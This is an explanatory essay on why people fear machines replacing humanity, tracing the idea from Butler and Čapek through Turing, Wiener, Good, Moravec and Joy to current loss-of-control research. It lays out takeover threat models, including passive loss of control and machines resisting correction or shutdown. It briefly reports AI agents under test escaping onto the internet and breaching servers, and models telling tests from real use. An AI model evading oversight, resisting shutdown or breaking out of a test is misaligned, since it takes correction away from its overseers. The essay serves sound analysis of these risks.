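# Why people fear that intelligent machines will replace humanity, and how that fear differs from concerns about narrow tools

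## What replacement means and how it differs from harm by a tool

People who fear that intelligent machines will replace humanity worry that humans will build machines more capable than themselves and then lose their place to them. Writers have voiced this fear since 1863, well before the first electronic computers, and it has returned with most advances in machines that calculate, play games or write. It grew after ChatGPT, released in late 2022, introduced the general public to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. By 2026, two members of the US Congress had proposed a bill to halt work on machines that people could not control.

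Besides fearing that intelligent machines will replace humanity, people worry about machines that do one job badly or unfairly, such as a screening program that rejects good applicants or a car that fails to detect a pedestrian. Both concerns are called "AI risk", which is partly why people arguing about them so often misunderstand each other. People also use the word "replace" to mean at least three different things, which adds to the confusion.

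### At work, in control, as a species

Replacement at work means machines do the tasks people used to do for a living. Replacement in control means machines, or institutions that run on them, make the decisions that shape society, and people cannot take those decisions back. Replacement as a species means people die out and machines carry on.

Machines have been replacing people at work for centuries without the other two following. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could gradually lose their influence over society, mention weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic as tasks that earlier machines took over while workers moved into more complex roles. It is unclear whether AI will follow that pattern. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with an advisory panel nominated by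 over 30 countries and international organisations, found no effect on overall employment in early evidence up to December 2025, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

People can lose control to machines without losing their jobs. If software sets a warehouse worker's shifts, route and pace, for example, she still has her job but no say in how she does it. Spreading the same arrangement across banks and ministries would produce something close to what *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the same review, calls "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. A lasting loss of control over the human future, whether or not people survive it, is usually called disempowerment. According to a footnote in *AI Loss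 of Control Incident Management* (2026), an irreversible loss of control will not always lead to extinction, though it may lock in a future in which people hardly matter. Kulveit and colleagues describe a comfortable version, "relative disempowerment", in which people keep their wealth and may even grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero.

Extinction does not require mass unemployment first. In the older takeover stories, a machine seizes control so quickly that most of its victims would have been employed until then. People could also, in principle, freely choose to be replaced as a species by machines. If an engineered virus killed everyone and left no machines running, humanity would be extinct but not replaced, even if an AI system had helped design the virus.

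The three senses of replacement are logically distinct, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that one may lead to another in practice, because wages and taxes are a large part of why firms and governments attend to ordinary people. If machines do the work, that incentive weakens. If it weakens far enough, markets may stop supplying what people need to live.

### Tools, general systems and agents

A narrow tool is a system built for one kind of task, used and stopped by people. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues gives as examples programs that rank web search results, classify animal species or play chess. A general system, such as a modern chatbot, can do many kinds of intellectual work, including work it was not built for. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions. Computer scientists have long used that word more loosely, and *AI Agents That Matter*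 (2024) points out that the traditional definition, anything that perceives and acts on its environment, includes a thermostat. Superintelligence, which remains hypothetical, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

A system can score high on one of breadth, independence and ability and low on another. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) graded four systems from 0 to 5 on several such scales. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, got 1 for generality because it can do nothing else. A Waymo self-driving car got 4 for autonomy but only 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5 got 3 for generality and 2 for autonomy, since it could converse on many subjects but could not act outside the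 conversation. None of these three is an obvious candidate to replace humanity, because the fear is of a machine that is broad, able and independent at once.

### The narrative in four steps

In most versions of the fear, machines become more capable than people and their advantages compound. The machines' aims, or their owners' incentives, diverge from human interests, and by the time this matters, people can no longer correct the course.

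Machines can exceed people only if nothing about thinking depends on a living brain and engineers can build machines that are capable across many tasks as well as excellent at some. A machine that outplays every human at Go threatens Go professionals, but to take control it would also need to plan, persuade, handle money and recover from its own mistakes. How capable a machine must be depends on what replacement means. To take a job, it only has to be cheaper at a quality the employer will accept. The gradual replacement described by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require superintelligence, only machines that are more competitive than people in almost every social role.

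**Their advantages compound.** The best-known route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Advantages can also compound through ordinary copying and reinvestment. A surgeon takes years to train and can't be copied, but a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers allow and spend the profits on more computers. Whether each round of gains will feed the next faster than shortages of energy, data or chips build up is an open empirical question. Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would stall, hold its pace or accelerate sharply. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, finds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress levelled off with machines somewhat better than people at many things, workers would face a difficult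 labour market, but there would be some time to write laws.

**Aims or incentives diverge.** This step has two variants. In the first, the machine is misaligned, meaning it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. This requires a flaw in training that survives testing, and a system able to act on it. In the second, every machine may do exactly what its owner asks, and harm comes from the owners' incentives, even if nobody intends it. Labour has earned about 60% of US national income for over a century, by the figures Kulveit and colleagues cite, and a business that depends on workers and customers has to keep some of them content. The second variant occurs only if that dependence fades and nothing else, such as law or redistribution, takes its place.

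**People cannot correct the course.** This step matters most, because without it the earlier steps would amount to a bad period that people could end. Bengio and colleagues define control to include the ability to adjust or halt a system. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), likewise describes the risk as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A machine can actively resist correction only if it has the abilities to undermine its overseers, it tends to use them that way, and someone has deployed it where it can. Passive failure requires much less. It happens if nobody in a position to stop is willing to accept the losses that stopping would bring. Passive loss of control is therefore more plausible, and it is harder to detect because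 it may not happen on any particular day.

Sceptics of the more extreme outcomes, as Bengio and colleagues report them, mostly dispute the first and last of the four steps, arguing that machines will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judged the plausibility of loss-of-control scenarios to be weak, but still supported continued monitoring of the abilities that would enable them. Since the scenario requires all four steps, a good reason to reject any one of them is enough to reject the whole. However, multiplying four separate probabilities would understate its likelihood, because the steps are not independent, and greater ability itself makes a machine harder to oversee.

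### One firm, two kinds of harm

In an invented example of harm by a narrow tool, a firm receives a thousand applications for engineering jobs, half from men and half from women, and buys a program to rank them. The program was trained on the firm's past hiring, which favoured men, so it marks down details that appear more often in women's applications. The shortlist has 100 men and 50 women.

Suppose the ranking works well enough that the same firm's managers let a more general system conduct the interviews, then decide which posts to open, then set prices, choose suppliers and plan investments. Each extension saves money. Rivals are doing the same, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind. After some years the system correctly identifies most posts as not needing a human. The directors still meet, but they cannot follow the reasons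 behind the plans they approve, and the firm could not operate without the system. People have been replaced at work, because the firm no longer needs its staff, and in control, because it no longer answers to its owners, though everyone is still alive.

The two cases differ first in breadth. A ranking program only produces a list, so its errors are limited to that list. The system that runs the firm handles pay, contracts, safety and purchasing, and a flaw in its aims can show up in any of them, including where nobody thought to look.

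They also differ in who acts. The hiring program scores applicants and a recruiter decides whom to call, whereas in the automated firm the system sends the offers and signs the contracts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a similar example, distinguishing a financial adviser program that recommends trades from one that executes them. The recruiter is a weaker safeguard than she seems. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A tired recruiter with a thousand applications may likewise approve the program's scores with little scrutiny, but she can still read a rejected application, and her employer can order her to.

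This difference affects who can be held responsible. A woman rejected by the ranking program can complain about the firm that used it and perhaps the company that sold it. The law may serve her badly, but she has someone to sue. The owners of the automated firm are also responsible on paper, but holding people responsible usually assumes that they could have acted differently, and these owners have lost most of their power to do so. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list liability for agents' actions among the unsettled questions of governance. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves", which would leave no owner to sue.

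The damage is easier to see and undo when a hiring program is biased than when a firm is automated. No single applicant can tell that the ranking is biased, but someone with the records can work out that 20% of the men and 10% of the women got through. To check whether the men were simply better qualified, that person can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for details that suggest a woman. The firm can then retrain or discard the program and reconsider the people it rejected, though this repair is only partial because some of them will have lost years of a career. In the automated firm, the harm may look like success because profits are up. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a whole economy could thrive by the usual measures while drifting away from what people want. Repair would also have to come from the directors, who have lost their authority.

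People tend to underrate the scale of harm that narrow tools can cause. If a hundred firms buy the same ranking program, it can shut the same women out of all of them, which is a serious injustice to many people but one confined to hiring. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think highly specialised agents are unlikely to cause effects across many sectors, while general ones can carry a problem from one domain into another. The threat from a single automated firm should not be overstated either, because it still faces courts, banks, tax inspectors and competitors run by people. It threatens humanity's control of its future only if those institutions are automated too, which is why Kulveit and colleagues write about whole economies and states.

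The last difference is how much evidence is available beforehand. The firm can test the ranking program on old applications before using it to reject new ones, but there are no past civilisations on which to test the claim about replacement. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some present harms, such as those from AI-generated media, have solid empirical support, while the case for risks from future abilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes the systems harder to test. Their statement that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into another company's servers. That incident is evidence about what agents can do, but it did not test whether they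 could replace humanity.

In practice the two cases differ by degree, and the same product can be either one. The ranking program in the example might well be a general language model with instructions to sort applications, since companies often sell general systems as tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on the software around it and the setting it works in. The ranking model can invite candidates if the firm gives it an email account, and it can hire them if it has authority to make offers below a certain salary. No single permission turns the tool into the system that runs the firm. The firm can also reverse the process by withdrawing permissions, as long as it still employs people who know how to do the work.

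## Machines as successors, 1863 to 1965

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, suggested that humanity might already be unable to take authority back from its machines. He had read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out in 1859, and he wrote to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius to ask where the evolution of machines was leading. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, is short and partly a joke, but later writers kept returning to its argument.

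### Butler's domesticated humans

Butler first argued that machines were developing much faster than living things. People had gone from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest steamship in the world, while animals and plants had hardly changed. Machines also went through something like natural selection, because people kept building the useful ones and stopped building the rest. Clocks, for example, might one day be replaced by watches and go extinct like the early reptiles. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He concluded that, over the ages, humans would become the inferior race.

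An obvious weakness in the comparison is that steam engines do not reproduce. Butler answered that people do this for them by building machines. People also fuel and repair machines, and reuse broken ones to make new ones. Because machines depend on people much as people depend on livestock, he expected machines to treat people kindly. He thought humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be better off than in their present wild state.

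The mach

ines that succeed humans in Butler's letter are benevolent, although Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* calls them hostile creatures in its introduction to a modern reprint. They replace humans in control, much like the "relative disempowerment" that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Butler still ended by calling for war to the death against every machine. If readers thought this impossible, he added, that only proved that their servitude had begun. The argument is clever because any refusal to act becomes evidence for it, but it proves less than it seems to. Ploughs don't govern the people who would starve without them. Dependence turns into loss of control only when the machines also make decisions that people can't reverse.

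Butler rewrote the letter in 1865 and again for *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country whose people have destroyed their advanced machines. The narrator translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded them. Its fictional author argues that nobody should take comfort from how little consciousness machines have now, because molluscs don't have much either and the more advanced machines are only minutes old compared with animals.

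The treatise also gives a better account of how machines could reproduce. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, Butler now likened a complicated machine to a city or society, and argued that machines of many kinds could reproduce collectively even if none could copy itself. Red clover, similarly, has a reproductive system even though it needs the bumblebee to reproduce.

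The fictional author also explains why people go on improving machines that may displace them. Machines cannot struggle against one another as animals do, so people do it for them. Anyone who neglects the best machinery falls behind competitors who use it. This is the strongest part of Butler's case because it doesn't depend on machines being conscious or on anyone's malice. Kulveit and colleagues make nearly the same argument about companies that insist on human oversight.

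It is unclear how seriously Butler meant any of this. After some reviewers took the chapters on machines as mockery of natural selection, he wrote to Darwin to deny it (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*). He called his theory about machines "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. The editors' notes to the letter identify his target as Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which drew an analogy between the order of nature and divine government. In his preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, Butler repeats the denial and calls the chapters an example of the "specious misuse of analogy".

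Butler's disclaimers should be read with some caution, because he was apologising to Darwin, whom he admired, and had by then been rewriting the idea for nine years. In 1865 he had also tried out a rival view, in which machines are extra limbs that people have added to their bodies, so that humans and machines evolve together. He probably did not want a war on machines, but it is less clear whether he found the rest as absurd as he told Darwin. The argument about competition has to be judged on its merits in either case.

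The novelist George Eliot published a bleaker version in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). Her narrator imagines machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put unskilled people out of work first and highly skilled people later, until only the machines remain on the planet. The machines are unconscious, so nobody is left to enjoy anything they do. Butler thought she had taken the idea from him, though *Babbage Meets Darwin* also allows that she could have reached it independently.

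### The robots of *R.U.R.*

The Czech writer Karel Čapek built the plot of *R.U.R.* on the question of who makes the next generation of machines. He wrote the play in 1920, and it opened in Prague in January 1921. It introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour.

In the 1923 English version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a physiologist called Rossum discovers a substance that behaves like living matter but has a different chemistry. He spends ten years trying to make a man from it, and the result lives for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, takes over and leaves out everything a worker does not need, such as feeling happy or playing the piano. Domin, the factory's general manager, explains the design to a visitor, Helena Glory, by telling her that the best worker is the cheapest, not the most honest and hard-working, as she had guessed.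 He expects robots to make goods so abundant that people will no longer have to work.

Ten years later people are idle and have stopped having children. They have become superfluous in a world that no longer needs human labour, and Čapek offers no medical explanation for the lack of births. Jordan observes in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* that humans in the play were doomed even before the revolt.

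Helena, by now Domin's wife, wants the robots to be more like people, and the company's head physiologist secretly changes the formula for a few hundred of them, which gives the revolt a motive and leaders. The robots can carry it out because the factory, in the ordinary course of business, has sold millions of them. They far outnumber humans, and governments have bought them as soldiers. They kill everyone except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because he is a worker.

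The robots' victory cannot last, because even the best of them wear out after about twenty years, they cannot reproduce, and the recipe for making them is gone. Issues in Science and Technology's *Go to Hell Robots* (2024), a review of a new translation, recounts how they beg Alquist for the secret of their creation, which he does not know. Čapek resolves this by having Alquist discover two of the humanised robots in love, a new Adam and Eve. Without that ending, humanity would die out and leave no lasting successor.

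The robots are biological, unlike the metal figures that most people now picture. Čapek told the London *Saturday Review*, as Jordan reports, that old Rossum wanted to create an artificial man in the "chemical and biological, not mechanical sense". By 1935 he was complaining, in a column later translated as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, about the popular idea of robots with metal limbs and insides of wire and cogwheels. He also thought that critics paid the robots too much attention. A web guide to the play, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, quotes his protest that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". Jordan reads the play as a critique of mechanisation by a man appalled by the carnage of the First World War. The play is weak as a forecast, since an author can make births stop whenever the plot requires it. Its account of how people hand over power is more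 useful, because each sale of robots makes sense to the buyer.

### Turing's two radio talks

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the theoretical groundwork for the computer, had been fond of *Erewhon* since his teens. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he cited "The Book of the Machines" and proposed building a simple "child machine" that people would then educate. Butler had described machines evolving as people selected the useful ones, and Turing proposed developing the child machine by a similar process. Its structure corresponded to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution because an experimenter can choose changes intelligently, while natural selection depends on the less fit dying.

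Turing discussed the consequences in two talks for BBC radio in 1951. In "Can Digital Computers Think?" he reasoned that a machine that could think might think better than people do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, he said they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this to the possibility of pigs or rats overtaking humanity, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would come within the next thousand years.

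The other talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", gives his reasons for expecting machines to take control. He thought that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers. The machines would not die, so they could keep what they had learned, whereas a scholar's knowledge is largely lost at death. They could also sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and so keep improving without human teachers. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way that Butler described.

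The conclusion Turing introduces with "therefore" does not follow from his premises. Long life and good conversation are reasons to expect machines to outthink people, but a retired professor may outthink every cabinet minister and still have no political power. Turing did not explain how the machines would acquire power or why they would use it.

He may not have felt the need to, because the passage is partly ironic. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers in *The Essential Turing* (2004), dismissed these visions as "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, writing in 2015, heard "gentle mockery" of people who panic about machines, though with a serious edge. One can also read the talks as satire of intellectuals who assumed that machines would only take other people's jobs. In the second talk Turing predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their posts,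 then reassured them that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. In 1947 he had similarly warned the London Mathematical Society that the "masters" who planned a computer's work were as liable to be replaced as the "servants" who fed it cards.

However, Turing returned to the theme every year from 1947 to 1951, in a technical report, in a philosophy journal and on the radio. A friend from Cambridge recalled that he was often joking and serious at once. He probably believed that machines would surpass people and enjoyed how much the idea upset his colleagues. It is least clear how seriously he meant his line about machines taking control, since he attributed it to a satirical novel and moved on.

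### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). In 1959 he reported that a computer could learn in eight to ten hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took this as a warning. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in May 1960, he argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits, which makes them both effective and dangerous.

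Wiener worried mainly about speed. People may in principle be able to criticise and correct a machine, but if it acts much faster than they think, their criticism may come too late to prevent damage. Similarly, a car may hit a wall before the driver has seen it and braked.

Wiener then considered a fast machine with a badly chosen goal. Suppose an army trains a machine to fight by having it play war games, and scores the games by some rule for victory. The machine will pursue victory as the rule defines it, even if that means sacrificing everything the army wanted to protect, including the survival of its own side. Unlike Čapek's robots, it need not resent its makers to do this. Wiener compared the problem to stories about genies and magic charms that grant exactly what someone asks for. He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure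 that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

Samuel replied in the same journal in September, adding "A Refutation" to Wiener's title. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones it derives from them by rules the programmer supplied. Samuel granted that programs might rewrite their own rules, and that one machine might even design a better machine, but only after someone had instructed them how to proceed. He thought no machine could go from carrying out human wishes, however elaborately, to having a will of its own. Anyone who disagreed, he argued, had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

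Samuel's reply is a good one to Butler, whose machines become rivals simply by growing more complex, but a poor one to Wiener, whose war machine has no will of its own and does precisely what its programmers specified. Samuel gave his own program the rules of the game and a method of learning, but he could not have given it the moves that beat him, or he would have played them himself. A programmer can therefore be the source of everything a machine does and still fail to foresee what it will do. If Samuel was right, a disaster would be the programmer's fault, but knowing that would not help anyone stop it in time.

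Samuel mentioned one possible exception, machines built as "neural nets", as today's language models are. Nobody would know their internal connections, so their behaviour would be unpredictable and potentially dangerous. He wasn't worried, because the largest nets anyone could then build were closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, but he thought practical machines of this kind would need a much closer look.

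### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, took up the possibility that Samuel had granted in passing, of one machine designing a better one. His argument, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), is the origin of the idea of recursive self-improvement as people discuss it now. It takes up only a few sentences, which come to this:

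1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, meaning one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine is therefore better than people at designing machines, and could design one better than itself.
4. That machine would be a better designer still, and could repeat the step.
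5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step is more reasonable than it may look. If the first machine is the best that people could design, and it designs better than they do, it should be able to design a better one. The same reasoning applies to its successor, so each machine is better than the last. But an explosion also depends on how much each step adds and how long it takes, which this reasoning does not establish.

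Suppose a hypothetical first machine has an ability of 100 on an invented scale and each redesign takes a year. If every redesign adds 10%, the tenth successor is at about 259 and the growth continues. If the first redesign adds 10 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before, every machine is still better than its predecessor, but none reaches 120. Both cases are consistent with Good's first four steps, but only the first resembles an explosion.

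Good's argument therefore also needs a premise he did not prove, that each improvement makes the next at least as easy. In its favour, a cleverer designer may find better methods and work faster, which would shorten each round. Against it, designers usually make the easy improvements first, and even a brilliant one has to wait for factories to build new hardware and for experiments to finish. Reasoning alone cannot show which effect is larger, and in 1965 there was no evidence either, because machines did almost no machine design. Only recently have researchers had AI systems whose contribution to AI research they could try to measure.

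Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. They did not, which counts against his sense of timing, but his argument concerns only what would follow if such a machine existed. His condition that the machine be docile is harder to set aside, because he made the benefits depend on its willingness to explain how to control it and offered no way to ensure that it would be willing.

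Good nevertheless opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in a 1998 autobiographical note that "survival" should probably read "extinction". He had come to believe that international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines, much as the fictional author in *Erewhon* had argued about competition between manufacturers.

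## Robots and living bodies, 1988 to 2026

Good's ultraintelligent machine had no particular body, so people would still have had to build whatever it designed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to take over the building as well. In *Mind Children* (1988), he forecast robots that could think and act as people do, within forty years according to the publisher's description on LibraryThing's *Mind Children* page. A passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children* describes machines that would maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Such machines would replace humans as a species, which Moravec welcomed because he thought of the robots as humanity's children.

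### Moravec's paradox

Moravec acknowledged in the same book that programmers could fairly easily get a computer to perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but found it difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes programs that, by 1965, could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, but even the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and they often failed completely.

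Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, the animals that survived were those that saw and moved well, so natural selection has organised large parts of the brain for seeing and moving. People are not impressed by these skills because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought people were not very good at it in absolute terms and only seemed good because they had no competition. If he was right, how hard a skill is to engineer depends on how long it has been evolving, and how hard it feels to people is a poor guide. He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

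Chess shows the gap between machines' reasoning and their physical skill. In 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but even the best robotic systems for moving ordinary chess pieces were complicated and unreliable. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Moravec, in Edge's *Ripples and Puddles*, attributed the victory to enormous searches, stored openings and endgames, and a carefully tuned method of scoring positions. Most six-year-olds could have moved the pieces, but Deep Blue had no arm, so a member of IBM's team sat across from Kasparov and moved them for it.

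The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox is a general rule. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, including ones easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, and ones hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers leave these out because they find them uninteresting, so the remaining tasks seem to show that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. He also objects that reasoning about open-ended matters such as law requires common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for machines.

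His first objection is right, so nobody should use the paradox to predict which ability machines will acquire next. It doesn't affect the observation about chess, which only compares two particular skills. The list of tasks that are hard for machines also changes. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining every cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Vision used to be a standard example of the paradox, and Narayanan warns that robotics could stop being one just as abruptly.

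### Warwick, Joy and the replies to Joy

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, thought a machine takeover was almost inevitable. In *March of the Machines* (1997), he argued that firms would automate to make money and armies would give weapons more autonomy to keep up with their rivals. He also argued that some machines that modified themselves might develop something like a will to survive, and that these would be the hardest to switch off. This last argument is better than the prediction on the book's cover that robots would have the brain power of cats within five years. Warwick also weakened his case by suggesting that Deep Blue had deliberately let Kasparov win their 1996 match. John Durant, reviewing the book for the *New Statesman*, could not tell how seriously Warwick meant such claims.

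Bill Joy was harder to dismiss, because he was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and had spent his career building the technology he now feared. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that if chips kept improving, computers in 2030 would be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would make an intelligent robot possible. It was then "only a small step to a robot species", meaning robots that make evolved copies of themselves. This copying worried him most, because a robot could multiply, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He saw the same danger in engineered organisms and microscopic machines.

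Joy also worried that people might give up control without robots seizing it. He quoted a passage in which people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is so complicated that switching them off would amount to suicide. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. His bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called him criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. The passage describes what Bengio and colleagues now call passive loss of control.

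Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused Joy of ignoring everything except the technology. They compared him to the futurists of the 1950s, who expected a nuclear power plant in every home and overlooked the protesters, regulators and worried neighbours who later slowed the industry to a crawl. Brown and Duguid complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial, and they considered the step to a robot species extremely large. They also thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning ability and common sense of a five-year-old.

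Their judgement about language now looks wrong, since anyone can hold a fluent conversation with a chatbot. The complaint about counting holds up much better, because Joy never said how a robot would get the materials and factories to make another robot.

### How the two kinds of body compare

Machines have been stronger than people since the first cranes, and they also keep working longer. The space probe Voyager 1, launched in 1977, sent data for more than 45 years in a vacuum that would knock out an unprotected person within seconds. Furnaces contain sensors that work at temperatures no animal could survive. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot company iRobot, recalls that thousands of its Packbots went to Afghanistan and Iraq, where they searched for nuclear materials in radioactive places and dealt with tens of thousands of roadside bombs. Moravec concluded that machines could move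 their industry into space, where people could hardly follow.

But engineers have to design a machine for each of these conditions, and one built for human surroundings tolerates much less. Strong radiation ruins ordinary chips. Humanoid robots, which are roughly human in shape and size, don't shed their own heat easily. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) mentions a project, ASAP, in which humanoids overheated and broke while researchers recorded them making fast movements. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) describes a conflict between energy, onboard computing and cooling. A bigger battery, for instance, lasts longer but adds weight. Factory managers may have to schedule time for the robots to cool down when they plan staff breaks.

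Living bodies have better touch and dexterity than robots. Someone plugging in a phone charger in the dark feels the plug catch on the rim of the socket and shifts it slightly. *X2Real* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, includes plugging in a charger, putting a ring on a rod and driving a screw. The control programs tested on it often got partway through these tasks but almost never finished them.

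Living bodies also repair themselves. A cut heals in days and a broken bone in weeks, using only food and rest, while a robot with a cracked joint needs a technician and a spare part. Living bodies can reproduce using common materials like food, water and air, and people need no technical training to do it.

The third person then takes nearly two decades to grow up. Almost all the difficult work of making a robot is done before the parts reach the factory, which can then assemble the robot in a day or so and copy a trained control program onto it in minutes.

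### Lasting without people

The chips that control a robot begin as quartz. Miners dig it up, and a furnace heats it with carbon to produce silicon that is about 98 or 99% pure, which is too impure for electronics. A chemical plant converts the silicon into a volatile compound, distils it, and turns it back into solid silicon with perhaps one foreign atom in a billion. Another plant melts the silicon in a crucible, draws out a single large crystal and saws it into thin wafers. The crucible is itself made from exceptionally pure quartz, and much of the world's supply comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines there in September 2024, and they restarted only after crews had cleaned up and restored power.

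A chip factory then spends about three months building circuits on each wafer, in hundreds of steps. For the most advanced chips, it needs machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells these machines, and it depends on German firms for the mirrors and lasers. The factory also needs steady electricity, very clean water, many special gases, and technicians to replace worn parts. Other plants test the chips, package them and solder them onto boards. The robot still needs a battery, gears, sensors and motors, whose magnets usually contain neodymium from a different mine.

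Joy's "small step" includes all of this. Machines could replace people as a species only if they ran the whole chain, along with the power stations that supply it and the ships and lorries that connect it. No robot would have to copy itself, because machines of many kinds could reproduce collectively, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. But every task in the chain would need a machine that could do it. The tasks people still do are often the irregular ones that robots are worst at, such as clearing a jammed crusher or tracing a leak behind a wall.

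Machines could probably keep themselves running with less than the present economy. Older chips are much easier to make than the newest, a planner could stockpile spare parts, and much of a modern chip factory already runs automatically. Even so, a machine trying to survive would make the same mistake as the robots in *R.U.R.* if it got rid of people before it could replace their labour.

An intelligent system's dependence on people to keep it running protects them much less than it seems to, because those people do not necessarily control it. A system that controlled enough money could pay miners and technicians to keep working, and one that controlled enough weapons could force them. The dependence also does not restrain a system that makes no plans for its own upkeep, which could do something that killed everyone and then stop when the power failed.

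### What robots could do by late 2026

In researchers' tests, robots succeed at some simple tasks and fail at others that look just as simple. *Foresight* (2026) describes an experiment with real robot arms in which three control programs each made 40 attempts at each task on one kind of arm. One program succeeded in 8% of its attempts at a Lego task that required precision and 50% of its attempts at arranging objects, while another succeeded in 65% at arranging. On a different arm, a fourth program picked up three toys in 48% of 44 attempts. These rates are not the best that anyone could achieve, because the paper is about detecting failures and needed robots that sometimes failed.

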